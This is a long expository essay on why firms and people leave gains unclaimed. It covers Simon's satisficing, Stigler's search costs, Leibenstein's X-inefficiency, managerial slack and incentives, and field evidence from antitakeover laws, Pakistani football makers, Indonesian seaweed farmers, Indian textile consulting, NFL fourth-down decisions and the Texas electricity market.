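Looking for a better option takes time and money. In 1961 George Stigler argued that a rational buyer keeps searching until the expected gain from one more enquiry no longer covers its cost. By that standard, a house seller who accepts $16,000 may be maximizing, if the higher price he could expect by waiting isn't worth the trouble.

Simon had worked out a version of this mathematics himself. In the appendix to his 1955 paper, he showed that the lowest price a seller should accept today is the average price they could expect to get by refusing today's offers and choosing well afterward. Suppose a seller will get one offer on each of three days, and an offer lapses if the seller refuses it. Each offer is equally likely to be anywhere from $12,000 to $18,000.

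On the last day the seller must take whatever he is offered, which averages $15,000, so on the second day he should accept anything above that. If he reaches the second day, he can then expect $15,750 on average, so on the first day he should accept only offers above that amount. This plan brings in about $16,172 on average. Holding out for $15,000 on both of the first two days brings in $16,125, only $47 less. Holding out for $17,000 on both days brings in about $15,764, and taking the first offer brings in $15,000.

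A target can therefore do nearly as well as the best one, but only if it is roughly right. Simon points out that the seller needs almost complete knowledge of future offers to calculate the best target. A seller without that knowledge starts with a high target, watches what people offer and adjusts it.

Simon's main reply to Stigler was that adding search costs does not make the decision any easier, because the decision-maker must now also estimate the costs and benefits of further search in a situation that was already too complicated. Simon conceded that in a long-run equilibrium, a target that kept adapting might lead to the same choices as optimal search. But satisficing and optimal search still describe different ways of reaching those choices, and they can predict different choices wherever conditions change faster than targets adapt.

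In the bakery example, a maximizer and a satisficer can stop searching at different prices. Suppose each mill's price is equally likely to be anywhere from 90 cents to $1.10 a kilo, the owner needs 10,000 kilos, and each quotation costs her $40 of her time. If the best price so far is *r* dollars, one more quotation saves her 10,000 × (*r* − 0.90)² ÷ 0.40 dollars on average. That equals $40 when *r* is 0.94, so a maximizer stops at the first price of 94 cents or less. A satisficer who wants flour under $1 stops at the first price under $1.

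If the bakery wins a supermarket contract and needs 40,000 kilos, the maximizer's limit drops to 92 cents, because each cent saved per kilo is now worth four times as much. The satisficer's limit does not have to change.

A change that affects profit but has nothing to do with flour is a better test. Suppose the landlord raises the rent by $3,000. This changes neither the price of flour nor the cost of a quotation, so the maximizer has no reason to search again. The satisficer now misses her profit target, so she starts calling mills. An unexpected tax rebate should make her stop looking even when further savings are still worth the effort.

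Poor results in general make a less reliable test, because a maximizer may infer from them that something is wrong with her current methods and that a search would be worthwhile. The farm-implement makers with above-average costs present this problem. Even the rent rise would not be conclusive if it left the bakery short of cash or close to bankruptcy, since a maximizer might then also have urgent reasons to look for savings.

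The two theories differ most when searching becomes cheap. If software cuts the cost of a quotation from $40 to 40 cents, the maximizer's limit for 10,000 kilos falls from 94 cents a kilo to 90.4, and almost any saving becomes worth pursuing. The satisficer keeps accepting 99 cents unless her target changes. Simon expected targets to rise when good options are easy to find, so a person would probably become more demanding, but a program with a fixed instruction to buy flour for under $1 would not.

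## Slack and X-inefficiency: when decision makers do not bear the loss

Simon's house seller and the bakery's owner keep any extra money they find, but most decision makers in large firms keep very little. The bakery's shop manager would have kept $20 of a $400 saving on flour, and that small share alone was enough to stop her from calling the mill.

Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, argued that losses inside firms were much larger than the losses from misallocation that economists usually studied. A monopoly that charges too much, for example, sells too little, so labour and materials go to less valuable uses elsewhere. Economists had estimated such losses and found them very small. Arnold Harberger put the cost of monopoly in the United States in the 1920s at less than a tenth of 1 per cent of national income. Estimates of the gain from lower tariffs ran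 from under a hundredth of 1 per cent for a group of Latin American countries to at most 1 per cent for Britain. Leibenstein remarked that nearly all these gains amounted to no more than a month's growth.

The reason is the same arithmetic that makes profit flat near its peak. When a monopoly raises its price, the economy loses only on the units customers no longer buy, and the average loss on each is half the price increase. Leibenstein supposed that monopolies produced half of national output, charged 20 per cent too much and lost 30 per cent of their sales. The loss is then ½ × 0.20 × 0.30 × ½, or 1.5 per cent of national output. He thought those assumptions were far too pessimistic, since estimates put monopoly prices only about 8 per cent above competitive ones. With that figure, and lost sales reduced in proportion, the loss falls to 0.24 per cent.

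Waste inside a firm raises the cost of every unit it makes, so the loss shrinks only in proportion to the waste. If monopolies produce a third of national output and a lack of pressure lets their costs rise by 0.3 per cent, the economy loses 0.1 per cent of its output, about as much as most estimates of the loss from monopoly and tariffs. Leibenstein thought managers could cut costs by far more than 0.3 per cent if they had to. He called the missing efficiency X-efficiency because motivation was a large part of it but not all.

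### The evidence from factories

His main evidence came from teams that the International Labour Organization (ILO) had sent to factories in Asia and the Middle East. The teams rearranged machines, changed how workers handled materials, reduced waste and sometimes introduced payment by results, all without new capital. Labour costs per unit fell by 5 per cent at a Thai cigarette maker, 9 per cent in Malayan furniture making, 43 per cent in Israeli refrigerator assembly and 83 per cent in one operation at Indian engineering firms. Savings above 25 per cent were common.

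These percentages leave out materials. If labour makes up a fifth of a product's cost, a 29 per cent saving on labour cuts the total cost by less than 6 per cent, unless other costs fall too. Leibenstein acknowledged that nobody had shown the factories to be typical, and that some of his cases combined better motivation with new knowledge or extra inputs.

Leibenstein had similar evidence from elsewhere. Two Egyptian oil refineries stood less than half a mile apart, and for many years workers at one produced nearly twice as much as workers at the other. The less productive refinery began to catch up only when new managers took over the same workforce. In Britain, a study of 600 consulting jobs found that firms earned an average return of about 200 per cent on the consultants' fees. Leibenstein wondered why so few firms hired consultants.

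Leibenstein explained X-inefficiency by how much effort people make. An employment contract specifies hours and pay but can't specify everything a person will do in those hours. Nobody knows exactly how much a given set of machines and workers could produce, and a firm can't always buy good management when it needs it. People in firms therefore have some choice about how hard they work and look for improvements. When there is little pressure, many accept a less efficient workplace in return for a calmer, friendlier one.

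The best evidence that motivation mattered, and not just ignorance, is what managers did after the ILO teams left, when they had already seen better methods work in their own plants. When team members returned to some of the Indian and Pakistani factories a year or more later, they found that managers had gone back to the old methods. Elsewhere, managers kept an improvement in one part of a plant but never copied it to the others, although they could easily have done so.

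Leibenstein also showed how an entire industry could settle above its lowest possible cost. He assumed that firms set their effort by looking at what their rivals' costs had been. Suppose each firm's unit cost is $30 plus 60 per cent of last year's industry average. If the average starts at $100, it falls to $90, then $84, and eventually settles at $75, even if every firm could produce for $60. Nobody feels pressed to go lower, because nobody else has. (A newcomer that did produce for $60 would upset this, so the result depends on how easily such firms can enter and grow.)

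### Stigler's reply

The article became famous and, according to *Retrospectives*, a history of the dispute by Perelman (2011), drew a "firestorm of criticism" led by George Stigler. Stigler had already explained why a rational buyer might stop searching early, and in 1976 he made a similar argument about effort. He argued that a factory getting less output from the same people and machines is also producing something else, such as leisure or easier work. A payment scheme that makes workers produce 50 per cent more also makes them more tired, and an economist who counts only the extra output leaves out the added fatigue.

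Stigler also attributed some of what Leibenstein called X-inefficiency to ignorance and error. He thought waste would not be a useful idea in economics until somebody had a theory of error. Leibenstein (1978) replied in *X-Inefficiency Xists* that Stigler's case ended in nonscientific appeals.

Much of the disagreement between Leibenstein and Stigler is about words. Suppose a manager goes home early on Fridays, and this costs the firm $10,000 a year. Leibenstein would call the $10,000 X-inefficiency. Stigler would say the firm had produced free time for the manager instead of $10,000 in profit. They would agree about the hours, the profit and the manager's enjoyment, since Leibenstein also thought that people exchanged effort for comfort. Both would tell a shareholder that the firm earned less profit than it could have.

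Their factual disagreement is about whether the firm could cheaply have done better. If the manager would stay on Fridays for an extra $2,000 a year, he and the owners could make a deal that leaves them $8,000 to share. For Stigler's account to hold, arranging and enforcing that deal must cost at least $8,000, perhaps because it is expensive to check that the manager is really working. Leibenstein's account implies that such deals often cost much less than the gains, and that people fail to make them anyway. In principle, an economist can test this by offering the deal and seeing what it costs.

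Without some limit of that kind, Stigler's defence is hard to disprove, because an economist can explain any apparent waste by assuming that people in the firm gained enough unobserved leisure to make up for it.

Leibenstein (1980), in *Microeconomics and the X-Efficiency Theory*, describes a case that supports his side better, taken from a biography of Eleanor Dulles. Around 1920 she worked at a hairnet factory near New York whose owner never visited it. She persuaded the manager to try a scheme under which workers who produced 50 per cent more earned 30 to 40 per cent more. Labour cost per hairnet would have fallen by between 7 and 13 per cent, and the workers, who became "very much interested in their work", earned more too. This is only an anecdote, and Stigler could still object that the extra work may have tired them. But the workers apparently preferred the new arrangement, so the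 old one did not give them the best available mixture of pay and ease.

### Slack in good years and bad

Cyert and March's idea of slack overlaps with Leibenstein's X-inefficiency, but it concerns how firms use money they could do without. They saw a firm as a coalition of owners, managers, workers, suppliers and customers, each of whom must get enough from it to stay. Nobody knows exactly how much is enough, and people revise their demands slowly, so some get more than they need. Workers earn more than it would take to keep them, departments have staff they hardly use, and customers pay less than they would be willing to.

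Slack grows in good years and shrinks in bad ones because managers look for savings mainly when the firm misses its targets. For example, a firm that aims for a $10 million profit might let its costs rise whenever it could earn more.

| Year | Profit with no slack | Slack | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| 2 | $14 million | $4 million | $10 million |
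| 3 | $12 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| 4 | $9 million | none | $9 million |

Between years 2 and 4, the profit the firm could have earned falls by $5 million, but its actual profit falls by only $1 million. In a real firm the savings would come more slowly, because it takes time to cut staff and renegotiate contracts. Slack is useful partly because it lets a firm get through a bad year without losing people it needs.

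Leibenstein cited cases from Cyert and March in which unit costs rose while profits were high. He also quoted a company president whose firm's sales were within 1 per cent of forecast but whose spending missed its forecast by 30 per cent, mostly because of manufacturing problems. The company changed its production methods and hired engineering consultants only after this, although it could presumably have done so earlier.

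But cost cuts in a bad year don't always show that there was slack in the good years. A firm that stops repairing its roof saves money now but has to spend it later, and workers who fear for their jobs may put up with a pace they would not accept for long.

### A manager who keeps 1 per cent

A small model shows how large the neglected gains can be. Suppose a manager keeps 1 per cent of any gain the firm makes, through shares and bonuses, and that obtaining a gain costs her $5,000 in effort, awkward conversations and lost evenings. Nobody compensates her for that cost. She goes after a gain of *G* only if

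**0.01 × *G* > $5,000**

so she ignores every gain below $500,000. With a share *s* and a private cost *c*, she ignores every gain below *c*/*s*.

| Share she keeps | Private cost $50 | Private cost $500 | Private cost $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50 | $500 | $5,000 |
| 10% | $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| 5% | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 1% | $5,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| 0.1% | $50,000 | $500,000 | $5 million |

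Doubling a decision maker's ownership share halves the smallest gain to the firm that is worth her effort, and so does halving the effort. An assistant or software that takes over the tedious part of the work can therefore make as much difference as a large grant of shares.

Now suppose that ten separate gains of $400,000 are available. Each would bring her $4,000 and cost her $5,000 to secure, so she ignores all ten. This leaves her $10,000 better off than if she had pursued them, and the other owners $3.96 million worse off. If a single effort costing $5,000 would secure all ten, she would make it, because her share would be $40,000. Her choice depends on the size of the gain from each decision, so a firm can lose a great deal through neglect even when each decision is sensible for the manager.

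A bonus of $1,100 for each gain would also change her mind. The owners would gladly pay it, but they would have to know the gains existed, and she is the person best placed to tell them.

Owners can also threaten her job. If ignoring a gain adds one chance in a thousand that she loses a job worth $2 million to her, ignoring it costs her an expected $2,000, and her threshold falls from $500,000 to $300,000. The threat can also come from a hostile takeover, in which an outsider buys control of a badly run firm against its managers' wishes and replaces them. If a new law makes takeovers difficult, her threshold goes back up, and the firm starts to ignore gains between $300,000 and $500,000.

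The model also applies to spending. The manager bears only $1 of every $100 the firm spends on a pleasant office or on generous raises for colleagues, so she may approve such spending even if each $100 is worth only a few dollars to her.

### Managers with less to fear

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, looked for these effects after American states made takeovers harder. They cited a survey of large public companies in which 90 per cent of chief executives owned less than 5 per cent of their firm. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty states passed business combination laws, which stopped a raider from merging with a target or selling its assets for three to five years unless the target's board had agreed beforehand. Raiders in the 1980s often paid for takeovers by selling parts of the target, so these laws made takeovers harder to finance.

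Simply comparing firms before and after a law could mislead, because a state might pass one during a local recession. Bertrand and Mullainathan could separate the two effects because a state's law protects firms incorporated there, wherever their factories are. Two factories in New York face the same local economy, but if one belongs to a company incorporated in Delaware and the other to one incorporated in California, only the Delaware company's managers gain protection when Delaware passes a law. They made such comparisons using about 224,000 yearly records of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

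| Outcome | Estimated change after a law |
|---|---|
| Production workers' hourly wages | up 1.3% |
| White-collar wages | up about 4% |
| Yearly chance that a firm closes or sells a plant (average 9%) | down 2.5 percentage points |
| Yearly chance that a plant is new to its firm (average 6%) | down 1.9 percentage points |
| Number of plants, employment and output of the firm | no clear change |
| Productivity rank within the industry | down 1.3 percentiles |
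| Return on capital (average 21%) | down 0.8 percentage points |

Bertrand and Mullainathan found that managers under less supervision opened or bought fewer plants, and also closed or sold fewer. Economists had often expected such managers to build empires. The paper concluded instead that the average manager prefers a quiet life, avoiding the trouble of starting something new or facing a union over a closure. Administrative offices were an exception, as their staff grew by about a tenth.

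The higher wages alone would not settle the dispute between Leibenstein and Stigler, because a raise moves money from shareholders to workers without wasting it. The fall in productivity matters more. It was largest two or more years after a law passed, so it doesn't look like a temporary disruption. But plant records don't measure how much managers enjoyed having quieter lives.

Some of Bertrand and Mullainathan's estimates were less secure. When they used only the states that eventually passed laws, the effect on production workers' wages halved and was no longer statistically significant. When they let large and small plants follow different trends, the fall in return on capital nearly disappeared. Unusually many plants were also new to their firms in the year before a law passed, so the firms may already have been following a different trend.

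### Did the laws protect anyone?

In 2016 the legal scholars Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan raised a more basic objection, that business combination laws added little to the defenses boards already had. By the mid-1980s a board could use a poison pill, a plan that issues new shares to everyone except the raider and so makes a takeover ruinously expensive. Once Delaware's courts had approved the pill, a board could adopt one whenever it needed to. Catan and Kahan also re-examined three influential studies of antitakeover laws and attributed each study's findings to flaws in its data or design. In 2018 Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry agreed that many results came from ignoring the legal setting, but they maintained that the laws did add some protection, partly because directors who use a pill can suffer for it.

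Baker (2021), in *Do State Antitakeover Provisions Matter?*, went further and questioned the statistical method that most of these studies share. Because states passed their laws in different years, the method sometimes compares newly protected firms with firms protected earlier, which gives misleading results if the effect grows over time. Suppose a law raises a firm's costs by 1 per cent every year it is in force, and that state A passes one in 1985 and state B in 1988. In B's first year, costs rise by 1 per cent in both states, so the comparison shows no effect. If A's costs were rising by 2 per cent a year, B's law would seem to have cut costs.

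The example shows that the flaw can hide a real effect as well as distort one. But Baker used methods designed to avoid the flaw and found no evidence that the laws materially affected corporate outcomes. Even a standard year-by-year analysis of data from earlier studies often showed differences between protected and unprotected firms at times that did not fit an effect of the laws.

Baker studied common measures of whole firms' performance, so his results don't directly overturn Bertrand and Mullainathan's findings about individual plants. They do weaken the assumption behind those findings that the laws gave managers protection they did not already have. Earlier studies also disagreed about whether the laws reduced takeovers. One found that takeover attempts rose 48 per cent less in states with the laws, and another found little sign of a reduction. *Does Corporate Governance Matter in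 Competitive Industries?* (Giroud and Mueller, 2009) found that performance fell after the laws only in industries with weak competition, but it relied on the same laws. The quiet life remains a plausible account of how many managers behave, but the takeover laws are no longer strong evidence for it.

### The footballs of Sialkot

Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2015), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, had better control over their test because they created the untapped gain themselves. They worked in Sialkot, a Pakistani city with a cluster of football makers. A traditional football has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, which workers cut from sheets of artificial leather (NBER, *Organizational Barriers to Adoption of New Technology*, 2015). Hexagons fit together without gaps, but pentagons don't, so cutting them always wastes some material. Atkin and colleagues designed a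 die, or shaped cutting tool, that packs the pentagons more tightly.

PR Newswire's *Innovation Isn't Enough* reports that mathematicians had published the arrangement in 1990 and that a YouTube video showed a Chinese factory using it, yet apparently only one firm in Sialkot knew of it. The die would save an average manufacturer $1,377 a month. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, puts this at about 1 per cent of total costs in a business with an average profit margin of 8 per cent. If a ball sells for $10 and costs $9.20 to make, the die would add about 9 cents to a profit of 80 cents, an increase of more than a tenth.

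The researchers randomly divided 132 firms into three groups and gave the die to the 35 firms in one group. After 15 months, very few firms were using it, although nearly all would have gained from it.

Most firms paid their cutters by the piece. A cutter earned nothing for saving material, and the new die slowed him down, at least at first. In the threshold model his share *s* is zero, so no gain is large enough to make him want the die. Atkin and colleagues suspected that workers were resisting it, partly by misinforming owners about its value.

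The researchers tested this with a second experiment among the firms that had received the die. At a random half of these firms, they offered one cutter and one printer about a month's earnings each for showing the owner that they could use the die competently. LSE's *Pakistan's football factories score goal for innovation* reports that half of the firms that accepted the offer went on to adopt the die. The payment was small for a firm, and its effect on adoption was statistically significant. The researchers found no clear relationship between adoption and the ability of workers or managers, the size of the firm or the quality of its footballs.

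This experiment comes close to a test that would distinguish Leibenstein's view from Stigler's. The researchers offered workers a payment that was small compared with the gain, and several firms that had left the die unused began to use it. Stigler could reply that the researchers knew what the die was worth and the owners did not, and that finding out would have cost the owners something. Owners had learned much of what they knew about the die from the workers it slowed down. To be paid, workers had to demonstrate the die to the owner, so the payment may have worked partly by informing him.

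## Feedback: firms optimize what they can measure

The Sialkot payment changed both the cutters' pay and the owners' information. To find out whether someone failed to see a gain or declined it, a researcher has to change only what that person knows. Someone who hadn't seen the gain will probably act on the news. Someone who had seen it and didn't want it will carry on as before, but so will someone who doesn't believe the researcher.

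Without an experiment, the next best thing is to watch one person make two decisions with the same motives but different feedback.

### Quantity and price in one business

In *Bagels and donuts for sale*, Levitt (2016) analyzed the records of a bagel and doughnut delivery company run by an economist trained at MIT. The records cover more than 80,000 deliveries over twelve years, or roughly 27 every working day. Levitt found that the economist was extremely good at choosing how many bagels and doughnuts to deliver but charged too little throughout.

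The business was simple enough that both decisions could be tested fairly directly, because the cost of one more bagel was easy to observe. Suppose a bagel costs 40 cents and sells for $1 (these numbers are invented), and nobody wants yesterday's bagels. An extra bagel covers its cost if it sells on at least 40 per cent of days. If an office wants anywhere from 31 to 50 bagels a day, with each number equally likely, the best delivery is 43, because the forty-third bagel sells on exactly 40 per cent of days. A researcher can therefore check the quantity by comparing the cost of the last bagel with the average revenue from it.

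Checking the price is harder, because the best price depends on how many customers a higher one would drive away. Suppose that at $1.20 the same office would want two fewer bagels a day. The best delivery is then 42, and the average daily profit rises from $21.90 to $28.14. The seller who charges $1 misses more than a fifth of the profit he could make, even though he delivers almost the same number of bagels as he would at $1.20.

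He also has no easy way to notice that his price is wrong. Every delivery gives him a count of leftovers, so if he has been bringing 48 bagels to this office, he will see within a few weeks that he is throwing too many away. But if he brings the right quantity for the wrong price, the leftovers look normal. To learn about the price, he has to change it and then distinguish a fall of about two bagels a day from the ordinary variation between 31 and 50, which could take many deliveries if the effect were small.

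Levitt's comparison rules out some explanations for the low prices. The seller was an economist, so he knew the theory, and he would hardly have taken such trouble over quantities if he didn't care about profit. Poor feedback is therefore a likely cause, but it isn't the only one, because a price affects customers in a way that a delivery of 43 bagels instead of 48 does not. Like the managers in McCann and Shinkle's survey, he may have thought a higher price unfair or worried that customers would resent it. The comparison makes it more likely that he failed to see the gain from raising prices, but it can't show that he would have raised them if he had seen it.

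### Farmers who already had the data

Seaweed farmers in Indonesia's Nusa Penida district cut raw seaweed into pieces called pods, tie the pods to lines in shallow water, and harvest them 35 to 40 days later. They have done this since the early 1980s, with many harvests a year, so they have had plenty of chances to learn what works.

*Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) surveyed 489 of these farmers, who had grown seaweed for 18 years on average. Almost all could state the distance between their lines, and almost all had an opinion about the best distance between pods. But 86 per cent could not say how big their pods were, and 87 per cent would not guess at the best size.

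The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. For 65 of them, the farmers cut their pods as usual, and the researchers sorted these into small, medium and large before planting them on separate lines. Switching from his average size to the best of the three would have raised a typical farmer's income by an estimated 7 per cent, and switching from the worst to the best would have raised it by 23 per cent. On the other 52 farmers' plots, the researchers tried a wider range of sizes, and the typical gain from switching to the best size was 38 per cent.

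These are predictions from the trials, not measured increases in income, and they assume that seaweed prices and farmers' other practices would stay the same. Farmers were much closer to the best choice on the distance between pods, which they did pay attention to. The trials compared distances of 15 and 20 centimetres, and 15 was better for 80 per cent of farmers. Most farmers already used a distance of about 15 centimetres.

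Because the farmers paid little attention to pod size, each of them had planted many sizes every season for years, and could in principle have noticed which ones grew best. Hanna and colleagues explain why they didn't with a model in which paying attention takes effort. Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that pod size matters, that getting it right would be worth $500 to him if it does, and that keeping track of it would take time and trouble he values at $20. The expected gain from tracking it is only $10, so he doesn't bother. If size does matter, he loses the $500, and because he isn't tracking it, he never sees the evidence that would correct him.

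Stigler's buyer, by contrast, has a reasonable idea of what he might find, so his loss from stopping is limited to the time and money that more searching would take. The farmer's loss has no such limit, because he wrongly believes there is nothing to find. In the rule for when anyone acts, the gain he notices is zero, however large the real gain is.

Hanna and colleagues suggest several reasons why farmers might overlook pod size in particular. At harvest, farmers can still see the distance between pods, but not how big each pod was when they planted it. Experience with other crops may also have misled them, if seed size usually matters less than spacing. As a possible parallel, Hanna and colleagues cite an account of farmers in northern India who, after replacing their bullocks with tractors, put blankets over the hoods in cold weather, which could make the engines overheat, and neglected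 the air and oil filters.

The risk of overlooking something important also grows with the number of factors that might matter. Suppose each factor has a 20 per cent chance of being important, and a farmer wrongly dismisses one in ten of the important ones. Each factor then has a 2 per cent chance of being an important one he ignores. The chance that he ignores at least one important factor is about 18 per cent with 10 factors and about 64 per cent with 50.

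The trials let the researchers test whether data alone would help. The farmers were present for planting, helped with weighing, and could see all the results as they came in. After the trials, the researchers found no significant change in the farmers' methods compared with a control group. They then gave each farmer a simple table of the results from his own plot, showing which size had earned the most, and talked him through it. About two months later, the trials had raised the share of farmers reporting a change in technique by 16 percentage points, from a base of 11 per cent in the control group. They had also increased pod weight by about 7 grams, on a typical weight of about 100 grams.

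The table gave the farmers no new data and no new incentive, so their response suggests that they had overlooked the gain rather than decided against it. If careful cutting had been too much work, they would have had no reason to change. Innumeracy is also an unlikely explanation, since they had got the spacing right. But the response was modest. The increase in weight was only weakly significant, and in one version of the analysis it was not significant. Most farmers reported no change. Some were probably close to their best size already, and others may have decided that the improvement wasn't worth the trouble.

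### When advice is not enough

Only about 10 per cent of the farmers said they would change their methods because a government body, a charity or a friend recommended it, while about 40 per cent said they would do so after seeing results from other plots. Farmers can therefore pass up a gain even after someone has pointed it out.

An experiment with large Indian textile firms shows how much help firms can need to use the information available to them. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants and compared them with other plants. According to IPA's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, the researchers studied 17 firms between 2008 and 2011. Much of the consultants' advice, as Hanna and colleagues point out, was about using information the plants already had or could easily collect,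 such as recording defects separately for each fabric design. The consultants also told managers to clear rubbish off the factory floor, but they did not recommend new machines.

The comparison plants received a diagnosis of their problems, while the others also had help putting the recommendations into practice. The Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a record of the trial, reports these results for the plants that had the extra help:

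| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Quality defects | down by about a third |
| Inventory | down by about a sixth |
| Output | up 9.4% |
| Productivity | up 16.6% |
| Annual profit | up by about $325,000 |

Bloom and colleagues estimated the productivity gain at 11 per cent in an earlier version of the study, circulated in 2011, so the exact figure depends on the analysis. With only 17 firms, some uncertainty is unavoidable.

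The consultants said the same work would have cost a paying firm around $250,000. If the profit estimate is right, the firm would have recovered that in about nine months. Leibenstein had wondered why so few British firms hired consultants when the returns were so high. The Indian experiment suggests that some owners don't know a practice exists, or don't think it would help, and so have no reason to pay someone to introduce it.

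Bloom and colleagues concluded that lack of information was the main reason the firms had not adopted these practices earlier. According to *Does Management Matter?*, NBER's summary of the research, owners had often not heard of the practices, and they did not appreciate how much the practices could improve performance. An owner who underestimates a practice has to be persuaded of its value as well as told about it.

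The plants that received only a diagnosis typically did not adopt the more complicated recommendations, such as daily quality meetings and clearly defined responsibilities. So the experiment doesn't isolate information as neatly as the seaweed trial. Consultants who spend months in a factory also do some of the work of changing it, which lowers the owner's cost of acting. Stigler could argue that the owners had known enough all along and had declined because of the effort. One fact counts against this: within three years, the firms that had the help opened more plants, which is an odd thing for owners to do if they had been avoiding trouble. (The quiet-life managers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study opened fewer.)

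Hanna and colleagues propose a way to test the information explanation in a case like this. Before giving any advice, the researcher should ask managers about their practices, such as how often someone cleans the factory floor. If managers are failing to notice things, the practices they say they don't know about should improve the most.

### Fourth downs since Romer

American football teams have had far better information, and they still took many years to use it. On fourth down, a team has one play left to gain the yards it needs, and its coach decides whether to go for it or kick. Romer's analysis favoured going for it on 1,068 fourth downs, but teams kicked on 959 of them, or about 90 per cent. It favoured kicking on another 1,604, and teams went for it on only nine. Coaches who were guessing would have made mistakes in both directions, but nearly all of these mistakes were kicks, so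 the coaches must have shared either a false belief or a reason to prefer kicking.

Coaches could easily have kept a false belief if they had only their own experience to go on. More than a fifth of them lost or left their jobs each year, so few stayed long enough to notice one extra win every twelve years. But after Romer's paper appeared, they no longer had to rely on experience. It had been on the internet for several years when a journal published it in 2006. That year Michael Lewis wrote for ESPN that people in professional football had found it easier to resist a useful new idea than to rethink their old ones.

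*The New York Times* later ran the 4th Down Bot, a program that published a recommended choice for each fourth down during games. According to *What was lost?*, a study of what teams lose by their fourth-down choices, there was still no known evidence that Romer's work had changed coaches' decisions.

*Analytics, have some humility* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2023) reports that teams now go for it more often and that their success rate hasn't declined. If the extra attempts had mostly been desperate ones, the rate should have fallen.

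Brill and colleagues also argue that the analysts who criticize coaches are overconfident. Analysts usually recommend the choice with the higher estimated chance of winning, and they get those estimates by fitting a model to past games. Brill and colleagues had data on 229,635 first-down plays from 2006 to 2021, but those plays came from only 4,101 games that produced a winner, and every play in a game shares the same result. They estimate that the data therefore contain about half as much information as the number of plays suggests.

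To see how much this matters, they built 101 alternative datasets by drawing at random from the real football games, so that some games appeared several times and others not at all. They resampled the drives within each game the same way. Then they fitted a model to each dataset and counted how many models recommended the same choice. They called a recommendation confident if at least 83 per cent of the models made it, and uncertain if fewer than 67 per cent did.

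In a 2023 game against the Indianapolis Colts, the New England Patriots were 17 yards from the end zone, four points behind, and needed three yards for a first down. Under one analyst's published model, going for it was a "strong" choice that raised the chance of winning by 3.6 percentage points. Brill and colleagues estimated the gain at 1.1 points, with a plausible range from a loss of 4 to a gain of 5. Kicking was the better choice in 44 per cent of their models, so a coach who kicked might have been right.

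Across all fourth downs from 2018 to 2022, 48 per cent of the recommendations were confident and 27 per cent were uncertain. In 44 per cent of cases, the estimated gain from the better choice was less than one percentage point, and most of the recommendations in those cases were uncertain. With gains that small, the advantage a coach seems to be neglecting may not exist. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the models don't account for which play the coach has in mind or whether "one yard to go" means a full yard or a few inches.

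Some small gains can still be identified with confidence, however. About a fifth of the recommendations worth less than one point were confident, as were about half of those worth between one and two points. Brill and colleagues note that such gains can add up to a large advantage over a season.

Coaches still lean towards kicking even when the answer is clear. When the recommendation was confident, they made the right choice 91 per cent of the time if they should have kicked, but only 49 per cent of the time if they should have gone for it. In Romer's sample, the second figure was about 10 per cent. The 49 and 10 per cent figures aren't strictly comparable, because Brill and colleagues counted only the clearer cases and included the ends of games, when a losing team often has to go for it. But the difference is so large that it probably reflects some real change.

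No researcher has informed some coaches at random and left others alone, so it is harder than in the seaweed trial to tell whether coaches failed to see a gain or declined it. Before Romer, they may not have known about the gain. For years afterwards the analysis was free and public and they kept kicking, so ignorance of it is a poor explanation for that period. They may have distrusted it, as the farmers distrusted advice, and Brill and colleagues show that some distrust of the analysts was reasonable. Or they may have believed it and kicked anyway to protect their jobs, as Lewis suggested. Public recommendations could also have weakened that motive, since a coach who kicks against a widely published chart now has to explain himself.

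Coaches also don't need the charts to see the clearer gains. Brill and colleagues ranked coaches by how often they made the right choice on high-confidence recommendations. The top of the list included John Harbaugh, whose team is known for using statistics, but also Ron Rivera and Pat Shurmur, who had more traditional reputations.

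## The fixed cost of optimizing: electricity bidders, retail chains and car rental

Much of the effort of optimizing has to be made only once. A football coach who learns how to judge a fourth down can use the method in every game. Similarly, a firm pays about the same for an analyst, data or software however many sales the answer will improve. Economists call this a fixed cost. Because of it, a gain per sale that is too small for one firm to pursue can be well worth pursuing for a larger one.

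Suppose a year of pricing advice costs $20,000 and raises profit by 1 per cent. The bakery, which earns $200,000, would gain only $2,000, so it should not buy the advice. A chain of 50 such bakeries would gain $100,000.

Size also affects how precise a firm should be. Take the earlier firm that sells 100 − *p* units at a unit cost of 20, and suppose it has many identical stores that all charge 54 instead of 60. Each store loses 36. Suppose also that each study of the price costs 1,000 and halves the remaining error. Because profit is flat near its peak, the first study saves 27 a store, the second 6.75 and the third about 1.69. The first is worth buying for a firm with at least 38 stores, the second for one with at least 149 and the third for one with at least 593. Each further halving requires a firm about four times as large, so even a very large firm should eventually stop buying studies.

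This assumes that the same answer works for every store. If each store needs its own study, the cost of finding the answers grows with the firm, and size helps much less.

### Bidding to balance the Texas grid

The Texas electricity market is a good place to test this because firms of very different sizes had to make the same decision every hour. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, studied the market from its opening in 2001 to January 2003.

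Generating firms sold most of their electricity under private contracts. A day ahead, they told the grid operator how much they planned to produce in each hour. Customers rarely used exactly the planned amount, so the operator ran an auction to make up the difference, which came to between 2 and 5 per cent of the energy traded. It worked as follows:

1. For each hour, a firm submitted a schedule of up to 40 points, showing how much more or less than planned it would produce at each price.
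2. The operator added up the schedules and found the price at which the firms' total change in output matched the change it needed.
3. Every firm that produced more received that price for its extra output. A firm that produced less saved fuel and bought power at the same price to meet its contracts.

Economists can seldom measure a firm's costs well enough to say what it should have charged. Hortaçsu and Puller could, because the cost of running a power station that is already on is mostly fuel, and they knew how much fuel each generating unit burned and what the fuel cost. They also had every firm's bids, so they could work out how much demand each firm's rivals left it at each price.

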